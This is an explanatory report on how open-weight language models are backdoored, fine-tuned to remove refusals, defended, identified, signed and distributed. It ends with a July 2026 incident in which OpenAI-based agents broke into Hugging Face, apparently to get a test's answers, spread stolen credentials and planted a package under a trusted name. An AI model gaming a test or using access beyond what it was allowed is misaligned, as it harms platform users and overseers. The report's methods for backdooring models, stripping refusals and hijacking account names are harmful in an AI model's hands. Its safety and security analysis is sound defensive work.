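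Cryptography can't protect the most common kind of backdoor in this way. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who install a trigger rule only through the labels of training examples. If training on those examples makes the model follow the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too.

Kaneko tested this on four language models, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on one position in the sequence, an attacker's Qwen2.5-7B model applied it to new sequences with 91 per cent accuracy, and a defender's model recovered it equally well. When the rule depended on every position through a secret key, both models' accuracy was close to 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

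The defender still needs examples that contain the trigger, and scanners struggle to find these. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly. Kaneko cites a 2024 study that built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer. A user therefore can't rule out an undetectable backdoor in a model from someone they don't trust.

Some defences don't require the user to find the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers, which works if the user knows roughly how large the attacker's changes can be. Another option is to verify the whole training run, including the random numbers it used. A short round of further training may not help. The same researchers show that any network can be rebuilt so that standard training leaves it unchanged.

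### Experiments and real attacks

Researchers carried out all the tampering described so far. PoisonGPT came closest to a real attack, since strangers could have downloaded it, but its creators revealed the edit. Researchers made 45 of the 47 backdoored models in the Microsoft study. The other two came from Hugging Face, where their names include the word "backdoor". As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of secretly altered weights harming users outside research. The malicious uploads that security companies have found on model hubs relied on code rather than altered weights.

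Two cases come close to deliberate tampering with a released model. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model, but said the sabotage hadn't affected its commercial models. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code in 19 per cent of ordinary tests, but in 27 per cent when the prompt said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely to be an accidental result of training the model to follow Chinese political rules than a deliberate backdoor with a political trigger.

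The DeepSeek case shows how hard it would be to confirm an attack. Even if investigators find a trigger, they have to show that someone planted it, and they can't determine anyone's intentions from the weights. Some attacks may therefore have gone unrecognised. But attackers may also have had little reason to try, because malicious code in a model file is easier to make and gives them control of the user's computer.

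## Continuing to train a copy on other machines

Most people who change the weights of a downloaded model do it openly, to make it suit them better. The original developer can't prevent this, whether the new training teaches the model tax law or stops it from refusing dangerous requests.

### Resuming a run or starting a new one

Resuming a training run exactly means that every weight ends up with the value it would have had if the run had never stopped. This requires the complete training state, the same data in the same order, and hardware that adds numbers in the same sequence, because rounding differences would otherwise build up. Continuing to train a copy without reproducing the original run requires only the weights and the architecture code. The model keeps what it has learned, but the optimiser starts without its running averages, and the weights change differently than they would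 have in the original run.

Developers of large models often resume runs because machines fail and files get damaged. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion weights whose checkpoint from step 3,009 was unreadable after a saving error, so the developers had to start the next stage of training from step 2,909. Sometimes developers don't want to resume a run exactly. While Google was training its PaLM model, the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, jumped on about 20 occasions. Each time, the team went back about 100 steps and skipped the data that had triggered the jump, according to *COPUS* (2026). Repeating the same steps with the same data would have caused the same jump.

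Outsiders usually have to continue training without the original training state, because published models normally don't include it. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) calls importing a checkpoint without the optimiser's averages a common workflow. Even a developer may have to save only the weights. *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (2026) considers it impractical to also save Adam's averages on machines with little power or a slow connection.

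### Why the model gets worse at first

Restarting the optimiser usually makes the model worse for a while. Adam moves each weight by

learning rate × (average gradient ÷ typical size of the gradient),

where the learning rate is a number that sets how large the steps are. Suppose the recent gradients for one weight average 0.1 but have a typical size of 1, because they mostly point in different directions and cancel out. Adam then moves the weight by a tenth of the learning rate. After a restart, Adam knows only one gradient, perhaps 1 or −1. The fraction is then 1 or −1, so the weight moves ten times as far, in a direction that depends on a single batch of examples. This happens to all the weights at once, until the averages have built up again.

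The learning rate causes a longer setback. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, so anyone who wants the model to learn much more has to raise it again. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) tested this by continuing to train a model on the same dataset. The loss rose by up to 0.1, which means the model gave the correct next token about 10 per cent less probability. When the model was trained on a new dataset instead, its loss on the old one rose by 0.35, which means about 30 per cent less probability.

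The usual remedy is a warm-up, in which the learning rate starts near zero and rises over roughly the first 1 per cent of training. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) compared warm-ups of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 per cent. Without a warm-up, the loss spiked in the first few steps, but after 50 billion tokens the length of the warm-up made no significant difference. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) reaches the same conclusion using a formula that predicts the loss.

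Another remedy is to keep the learning rate steady for as long as more training may follow, so that nobody has to raise it again. Outsiders benefit only if the developer publishes a checkpoint from before the final reduction in learning rate. Short fine-tuning runs mostly avoid the problem because they use a low learning rate throughout.

### What fine-tuning costs

For every token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition to produce the prediction. Working out the adjustments takes about twice as much again. The total is therefore roughly

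6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

Olmo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. The main training stage of the version with 32 billion weights used 5.5 trillion tokens. A small company might fine-tune it on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens:

- from scratch: 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations
- fine-tuning: 6 × 32 billion × 10 million ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations

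Training from scratch takes 550,000 times as much computation. The number of weights cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the number of tokens.

According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the main stage of training took 9.5 days on 512 graphics processors and another 35 days on 1,024. That is about 977,000 processor-hours, or $1.95 million at the report's price of $2 an hour. At the same speed, the fine-tuning would take 1.8 processor-hours and cost less than $4. Fine-tuning tends to use processors less efficiently. *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, reports that its processors ran at well below 10 per cent of peak speed in the final stages of training. But even at a tenth of the speed, the fine-tuning would cost less than $40.

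Memory is the bigger obstacle. At 14 bytes per weight, the 32 billion weights and their training state take up 448 GB, so the company would need at least six processors with 80 GB each. A popular alternative called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so the optimiser stores averages only for those.

Starting from scratch also costs more than the main stage alone. Including the later stages, Olmo 3 32B took 56 days and cost $2.75 million. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) adds that the developers used another 4.9 million hours on a different type of processor to generate training data for the model family.

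### Products built on another developer's model

Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, built its coding model Composer 2 by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages. Cursor first trained the 1.04-trillion-weight model on a large collection of data, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions and the training program rewarded good solutions. In a trial on a smaller model, more training in the first stage led to better results in the second. Cursor used AdamW, a variant of Adam, for the first stage. Moonshot had trained the earlier Kimi K2 with Muon, so the averages from Moonshot's training would probably have been of little use to Cursor anyway.

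eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, compared with 47.9 for Cursor's previous model. The scores don't show how much of the gain came from Cursor's training and how much from Kimi K2.5. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, a Cursor vice-president said that only about a quarter of the total computation came from the Kimi base, which would mean that Cursor used about three times as much computation on the model as Moonshot had.

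Cursor didn't mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2 in March 2026, which one of its co-founders later called "a miss". In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor was using the model through the hosting firm Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership".

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, did something similar with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) report in *Thomson* that the final training run cost under $450,000 and the whole project about $40 million, including staff, legal and tax experts, and earlier experiments. The team had at most three dozen engineers and scientists and used 368 processors. Its model averaged 78.5 on the company's set of benchmarks, compared with 73.0 for the original and 79.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues write that they almost completely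 eliminated forgetting, but this slightly overstates the result, since the coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9.

### What happens to refusals

Developers mostly teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it near the end of its training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the result as a "wrapper" around abilities that the model still has, which explains why more fine-tuning can remove it. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that a few harmful examples were enough to weaken refusals, and that even harmless data could weaken them. By 2026 other researchers had reduced the number to a single prompt without making the model less useful, according to *Fool's Gold* (2026).

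*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, using 40 settings for each combination of model and tampering method. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for specific and convincing help. Tampering may also damage a model so badly that it complies with every request but can't give useful help. When the researchers set no limit on this damage, one version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59 to 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They therefore counted only versions that had lost no more than a tenth of their MMLU-Pro score. Even so, the most effective attack on each of the 21 models produced a score above 0.74. Larger models were no safer. After training on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B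 scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B scored 0.93.

Users can also weaken refusals by accident, though the effect varies between models. In *DataShield* (2026), fine-tuning on a popular set of harmless instructions made Qwen2.5 much less safe but had no obvious effect on Llama 3. On Thomson Reuters' test with hostile prompts, the original Qwen3.5 scored 95.9 and the finished Thomson model 93.4. Snowdon, a version that the company and Imperial College London retrained to change the model's values, scored only 78.8.

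#### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that developers should test both the open-weight model they release and the modified versions attackers could make from it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested modified versions of gpt-oss-120b before its release. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. A short stage of extra training cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero, while it kept its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

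They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused. Even so, it beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, on only one of the company's four biology tests, by one point. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. The extra training hardly helped in cybersecurity. The model had never refused these tasks, and it mostly failed for general reasons such as managing its time badly. It couldn't complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

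OpenAI concluded that even the retrained model stayed below its "High" risk threshold, and released the gpt-oss weights. This is good evidence about gpt-oss, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. But the training dataset was fairly small, and the team didn't try giving the model back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The conclusion also rests partly on a comparison with other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

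Open-weight models have since become much more capable. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes for AI testing published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack (TechInformed, *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*), but it failed all 41 tasks that required taking control of the program that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. The strongest comparison models completed 20 of these on average. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so using it this way wouldn't require retraining it to remove refusals.

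### Attempts to make safeguards last

Some researchers have tried to make refusals survive further training. A method called TAR simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the weights until the simulated attack fails. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, developers of such defences often report that they withstand thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that they withstand only several hundred.

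In TamperBench, the published TAR model's worst score was 0.12 lower than that of the undefended model. But before any attack, it answered only 18 per cent of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended model. The researchers also applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some worked against an attack limited to 64 steps with 2 per cent harmful data. Booster, for example, cut the score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. It might protect a user whose dataset accidentally includes a few bad examples, but a deliberate attacker could use more steps and more harmful data.

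#### Removing dangerous material before training

A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), using models with 6.9 billion weights trained on 550 billion tokens. They removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. These documents made up 8.4 per cent of the main training data. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and put back the harmless ones. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats than an unfiltered one and showed no measurable loss of other abilities.

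The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as earlier defences withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless data didn't bring the knowledge back either. But the attack took only 17 hours on two processors and used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 steps can run many more. They suggest that the real obstacle may be getting good data, since the test questions and documents they used cost other researchers over $200,000 to make.

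Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, got a much less encouraging result for filtering alone. They removed medical documents from the training data of a model with about a billion weights, then fine-tuned it on medical papers. After only 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their own method adds one in the opposite direction to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. A model trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to reach the same level. The method also made the model somewhat worse at biology but barely affected its performance on general text.

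| Safeguard | Model size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 32 and 70 billion weights | Largely gone after training on 64 examples |
| Defences added after the main training | Various | Usually fail within several hundred steps |
| Filtering out biological threats | 6.9 billion weights | Resisted 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens |
| Filtering out medicine | 1 billion weights | Undone by 100,000 tokens |
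| The same with DETER | 1 billion weights | Undone by 2.09 million tokens |

The two filtering results differ by a factor of about 3,000, probably partly because the studies used different tests. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted text. A model can quickly get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, without learning many facts. The subjects and model sizes also differed. Even with DETER, the attacker needed only about 0.01 per cent as many tokens as the original training. But DETER's advantage over filtering alone grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest, so it may work better still in models of commercial size, though nobody has shown this yet.

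Filtering out only part of the training data on a subject may have no effect. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on its biology scores. Later training can restore some of what a developer left out. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which fine-tuning on the missing genomes improved some of the model's potentially dangerous abilities.

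Filtering also can't stop a user from supplying the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, their filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this. However, no model withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. This weakness may matter less for simple facts, because someone who can find the document can also read it. It matters more if the model can combine many documents into a plan the user couldn't have made.

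Filtering also doesn't work well against behaviour that needs no special knowledge, such as writing abusive text or going along with a harmful request. Cybersecurity is similarly difficult because a model's ability to attack software depends heavily on its ability to program, which few developers would want to filter out.

### The dispute over adaptable weights

Supporters of open weights argue that adaptation spreads control over AI beyond a few large companies. Chen and colleagues say an organisation that adapts a model can keep its data private, decide when to update the model, limit its costs and train in its own values. On their measure of political neutrality, the original Qwen3.5 scored 51.5 and the Thomson model scored 97.3, so buyers don't have to accept the political slant of a Chinese developer. Open weights also help safety research. Hossain and colleagues could test 21 models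 because anyone could download them, and O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study them.

Outsiders who adapt an open model have less control over it than the word "open" may suggest. The computer scientist James Landay notes in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that an open-weight model isn't the same as an open-source one, because the developer may keep the training data secret. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control over the data used to train Qwen3.5. A company that builds on such a model may therefore inherit a backdoor or other flaw that the company's own training doesn't remove.

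Critics object that a developer can't give these freedoms only to people with good intentions. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026), who runs Tech Against Terrorism, stresses that the developer also can't recall a model after releasing it. The training that lets Thomson Reuters change a model's political answers also lets someone else remove its refusals. A licence can forbid this, but it can't stop someone who ignores it.

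Hosted fine-tuning is a compromise in which customers send their data to a provider, which trains the model and keeps the weights. This lets the provider reject harmful data and test the result. Hossain and colleagues note that attackers can disguise harmful training data to get past such checks. Customers also lose some of the privacy and independence that supporters of open weights value most.

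Both sides can accept that refusals in an open-weight model won't stop a determined user. They disagree about what a developer should compare the model with once its refusals have been removed. If similar models are already available, one more release adds little risk and still brings the benefits of adaptation. But every developer can point to the previous release in the same way, so this argument sets no upper limit on how dangerous open-weight models may become. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would solve that problem, but it would also keep some useful models from people who would have adapted them for harmless work.

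## When two model files count as the same model

People copy, convert and retrain models, so many different files circulate under one model's name. Whether two of them count as the same model depends on why someone asks. After a break-in, a security team wants to know whether any bit of a file has changed. A hospital that has tested a model wants its replacement to give the same answers. A developer enforcing a licence wants to know whose weights a product started from.

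The security team's question is about identical bytes, which anyone can check by comparing hashes.

The hospital is asking whether two models behave the same within a stated tolerance, meaning that their outputs differ by no more than an agreed amount on an agreed set of inputs. The 4-bit version of the nine-weight network gives 3 for the input (1, 2), and the original gives 3.125, so with a tolerance of 0.2 they count as the same on that input. For (10, 20) they give 30 and 31.25, which is well outside the tolerance. Small differences can also add up. A third version that gives 2.85 for (1, 2) is close enough to the 4-bit version but not to the original. A company that compares each update only with the previous one can therefore end up approving a model it would have rejected at the start.

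The licence question is whether two files share a common descent, meaning that their weights come from the same earlier weights through copying, conversion or further training. Cursor's Composer 2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 share one, although Cursor's training changed the model a great deal. A model distilled from another's answers doesn't share its descent, however similar the two may be, because it never contained the other's weights.

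### Five hard cases

| Compared with the original | Identical bytes? | Same behaviour? | Common descent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file converted to another format | No | Usually | Yes |
| A 4-bit version | No | Depends on the tolerance | Yes |
| A lightly fine-tuned version | No | On some inputs | Yes |
| The same weights under another system prompt | Yes | Often not | Yes |
| A file silently replaced under the same name | No | Unknown | Unknown |

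Converting the nine-weight network from safetensors to GGUF changes the header and therefore the hash. If the converter keeps all 32 bits of each weight, the outputs stay the same. People often convert real models between two 16-bit number types, one of which covers a much smaller range than the other. Converting to the type with the smaller range may turn extremely small weights into zero, but this rarely has a noticeable effect. A converter that loses or changes the chat template can do more harm.

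People often treat a 4-bit version as the original. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), about an intrusion that July, says the company analysed the attack with the open-weight model zai-org/GLM-5.2. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company ran nvidia/GLM-5.2-NVFP4, a quantised copy from a different publisher. The shorter description is enough to tell readers what kind of model was used, but anyone repeating the analysis exactly would need the full name and version.

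A lightly fine-tuned version can match the original model on one test and differ from it on another. A buyer who compared only general knowledge scores might mistake one of the TamperBench versions with weakened refusals for the original.

Changing the system prompt can change a model's answers without changing its file. In its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI stresses that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, ran without the commercial product's system prompt and safeguards. OpenAI also mentions an internal model from the same family as its then-unreleased Astra, but calls it "a distinct model with different post-training" (the later stages of training). So OpenAI used one name for a model in two setups, but treated two models from the same family as distinct. Both choices are reasonable, but outsiders couldn't have guessed either from the names.

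A shared name doesn't show that two files are the same in any sense, because someone can replace a file and keep its name. OpenAI's report describes an example with a software package rather than a model. An AI agent stored its own package in one of OpenAI's internal caches under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that requested the trusted package by name could have received the agent's version, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

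### How hubs keep track of versions

Every model on Hugging Face is a repository managed with Git, a program that tracks changes to files. Each time a publisher saves a change, Git records a commit, which is a snapshot of all the files. Git identifies the commit by a hash calculated from the files, the author, the date and the previous commit's identifier, so changing a file or rewriting the history changes the identifier. Weight files are too large for Git to handle well, so the repository holds a short pointer to each one, with the file's size and hash. Because the commit identifier is calculated from these pointers, it also changes when the weights change.

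Most programs load a model by its name, in the form Author/ModelName. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) explain in *Model Namespace Reuse* that the usual loading command then fetches the latest version. Whoever controls the account decides what that version contains. A developer can instead pin the model by adding the identifier of a particular commit to the command. The program then loads that snapshot or reports an error. A developer who pins a model no longer receives corrections automatically. A pin also covers only one repository, so a model that loads its Python code from another repository needs a second pin.

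A file's hash identifies only that file, but you can use it wherever the file is stored, including on another hub or a USB stick. A commit identifier covers the whole repository, including the template and the code, but is of little use for files that have been separated from the repository.

Users also can't learn much from a model's name about what has changed. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) examined 52,227 language models and found 148 different naming practices. About 41 per cent of the changes to weight files appeared in neither the name nor the documentation. Some publishers used version numbers that separate major from minor releases, but the changes in the two did not differ significantly. All the models came from only 299 base models, an average of about 175 each, so including the base model's name does little to distinguish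 them.

Publishers can name a model's parent in an optional field of the model card, but Hugging Face doesn't verify what they enter. An empty field may mean that the developer trained the model from scratch, or that the publisher didn't fill it in. Even a well-known company may leave out the parent, as Cursor did when it launched Composer 2. Publishers can also imply a false parent in a repository's name. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found a repository called "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" that contained software for stealing passwords and other credentials instead of weights, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

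### Abandoned account names

Saraf and Balassiano, of Palo Alto Networks' threat research team Unit 42, found that anyone could re-register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. An attacker could then upload a malicious model under a name that other people's programs still requested.

If the owner deletes the account, those programs stop working until the attacker's model appears, which warns their developers. A transfer is more dangerous because the programs never stop working, so the developers get no such warning. Suppose a company buys another, moves its models to a new account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new ones, so nobody needs to change any code. If an attacker then registers the old account name and recreates the models, the redirection stops and the same requests fetch the attacker's files.

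The researchers tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. Both still offered models whose original accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one such account name for each service and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. Deploying the models through the two services gave them control of the environments the models ran in. On Vertex AI, this was a container with limited access to anything else. On Azure, they got the endpoint's permissions, which an attacker could have used to start getting into a customer's other systems. They removed the malicious code after the tests.

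They also found thousands of open-source projects, some of them popular, that referred to reusable names. These projects were at risk, but the researchers don't report any attacker having used the method.

The researchers told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks those models from being deployed. This protects Vertex AI customers, but not people who download directly from Hugging Face. The researchers also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, and wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed.

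A hub could remove the problem by never reusing an old name. GitHub, a code-sharing site, does this for projects that people were downloading often shortly before the owner deleted or renamed the account. Users can protect themselves by pinning a commit. An attacker who takes over the name can't produce different files with the same commit identifier, so a pinned request would fail instead of fetching the malicious model. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend keeping a checked copy in storage the user controls.

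### Signing a model

A commit identifier shows that files haven't changed, but not who made them. A digital signature connects the files to a publisher, wherever the user got them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a standard for this called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. According to OpenSSF, it works with models of any format and size. It has four steps:

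1. List the files. The publisher's signing program goes through the model's folder and lists every file, ideally including the configuration, the code and the chat template.
2. Hash them. The program calculates a hash of each file and writes it next to the file's path in a list called the manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes. For the 1.56 TB of Kimi K3, this would take 13 minutes at 2 GB per second.
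3. Sign the manifest. The program calculates a signature from the manifest and a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can make one.
4. Verify before loading. The user's program hashes the downloaded files again, compares the results with the manifest, and checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected publisher. It should also reject any file that isn't on the list.

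Suppose an attacker changes the chat template of a signed model. The hash of the changed file no longer matches the one in the manifest. If the attacker updates the manifest to match, the original signature is no longer valid. The attacker can then sign the new manifest with a different key, which produces a valid signature from a different signer. The check therefore works only if the user knows in advance whose signature to expect.

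Publishers can lose their private keys, and thieves can steal them. With Sigstore, a free signing service, publishers don't need to keep a key for years. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains, they log in with an existing account, such as one at GitHub, and receive a certificate that is valid only briefly. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log, where publishers can look for signatures they didn't make. To verify a model, the user has to specify the publisher's identity and the service that vouches for that identity, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. Organisations that don't want to rely on Sigstore can use ordinary key pairs or certificates with OMS.

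#### Who signs and who checks

OpenSSF introduced OMS in June 2025, and employees of Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and several other companies helped develop it. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says Google's Kaggle has also integrated the standard.

Fewer users seem to check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes NVIDIA's signing as real adoption, but notes that enforcement when a server downloads a model "remains manual". An unsigned or altered model will therefore load unless an operator has set up a check. Red Hat distributes a tool that adds the check automatically, but only for deployments the operator has labelled.

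Publishers may also sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave out templates and configuration. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested this common practice with an attack that changes the unsigned files. Signing and checking the whole release would prevent the attack completely, but the paper says this is rare on open model hubs, where people treat templates as editable. A signature on the weights would also fail to detect the altered chat templates that Fogel and colleagues tested.

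#### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone who controlled the publisher's key or account signed these exact files. That person could be a thief who took over the account. The signature also doesn't show that the publisher trained the model, what data went into it or whether it contains a backdoor. Google (2025) therefore slightly overstates the guarantee when it says signatures let users verify that they are running "exactly the model that was created by the developers".

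The signature also doesn't show that the files are the latest version. An attacker could offer an old release with a known flaw, and its signature would still be valid. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* adds that the same signed files look identical on two hubs, so users can't tell which hub distributed them. This helps most users, because they can verify a copy from any source.

A bigger practical problem is that many people run a file the developer never signed. Quantising a model changes its hashes, so the developer's signature doesn't cover the 4-bit copy. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap". The person who made the copy can sign it, but users then have to trust that person as well. One solution is for that person to publish the original's hash, the version of the quantisation program and the settings. Anyone could then repeat the conversion and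 compare hashes, as long as the program always produces the same bytes from the same input.

Fine-tuning also requires a new signature. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) suggests re-measuring only the parts that changed. This saves time with LoRA, but not when fine-tuning changes every weight.

### Component inventories

A company that uses a model usually combines it with other components. Its customer service assistant might consist of an open-weight model, a small set of additional weights from fine-tuning, a chat template, a system prompt and several software libraries. An inventory, which software companies call a software bill of materials, lists these parts with their versions, suppliers and, where possible, hashes. The two main standards for such inventories, CycloneDX and SPDX, now also cover models and datasets.

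Inventories are most useful when someone discovers a problem. If researchers find a backdoor in a widely used base model, a company with good inventories can search them for the model's hash and find the products that contain it. Without inventories, its staff would have to search by name and would miss renamed copies. If the inventories also list each model's parent, staff can find fine-tuned versions, which have different hashes.

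An inventory is only a statement by whoever wrote it. A supplier can leave out the parent model or not know what it is. Signing the inventory shows who made the statement, but doesn't make it true. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* points out that inventories list what is in a product but don't prove which hub those contents came from. For a hosted model, the customer often can't give a hash and has to enter the name the provider uses.

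### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI-based agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. But they also gained write access to parts of the hub from which much of the world downloads its models. Hugging Face traced their activity from 9 to 13 July, including about two and a half days inside its own network.

On 16 July Hugging Face said in its disclosure that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It also said its software packages and container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run) were "verified clean". Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July. In a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company said that the agents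 had accessed five customer datasets and that no other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

The two phrases in the first announcement express different degrees of certainty. Hugging Face makes its own packages and images, so it knows what their hashes should be. According to noze, the published versions matched. Other people make nearly all of the more than two million models on the site, and Hugging Face has no independent record of what each should contain. For these it can only search for signs of change:

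| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search the logs for changes made with stolen credentials | Uploads through the site's normal interface | Credentials that nobody knows were stolen |
| Look for new commits during the intrusion | Recorded changes to a repository | Changes to stored files that bypass Git |
| Hash the stored files again and compare them with the pointers | Weight files changed without a commit | Cases where the intruder also changed the pointer |
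| Compare the files with backups or outside copies | Any change since someone made the copy | Models that have no other copy |

Copies on other people's machines are the strongest check for tampering, because an intruder with full control of Hugging Face's systems could alter its files, pointers and logs together, but not those copies. The published accounts give no sign that the agents had that much control. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that two attempts to enter the main production database failed.

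But an intruder could change some models without that much control. OpenAI says an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and shared the credentials with other agents. In the logs, a change made with a stolen credential looks like one made by the account's owner. Hugging Face can identify such changes if it knows which credentials the agents had, but otherwise only the owner can say whether an upload was genuine. This may be why Hugging Face asked users to review recent account activity and replace their access tokens.

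According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches (separate lines of changes) in the company's own code. OpenAI later reported that an agent had modified a private code repository and opened a draft proposal to add the change to the main code. Somebody closed the proposal and deleted the branch, and the change never reached a release. The accounts are consistent if the review's finding covers only changes that remained in the code or reached published software. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, describes the finding this way and warns that it doesn't mean the agents had no write access.

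The agents' apparent goal makes it less likely that they altered models, since that wouldn't have helped them find the test answers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one of the Hugging Face employees who wrote the technical account told Fortune that every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud provider was only a simulation. Both detailed accounts come from companies involved in the incident, though each worked with outside security specialists. Together they are good evidence that the agents didn't tamper with public models on a large scale, but weaker evidence about any single, rarely used model.

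Users can check the models they depend on without relying on either company:

- Someone who downloaded a model before 9 July can hash those files and compare the results with the hashes that Hugging Face now shows, or with a new download.
- Someone who recorded the commit identifier can request that exact commit, download it again and check the weight files against the hashes in its pointers.
- Someone with neither can check the publisher's signature, if there is one, or compare the files with a copy on another hub. The other hub must have received its copy before the intrusion or directly from the publisher.
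- The publisher can compare the public files with the originals.

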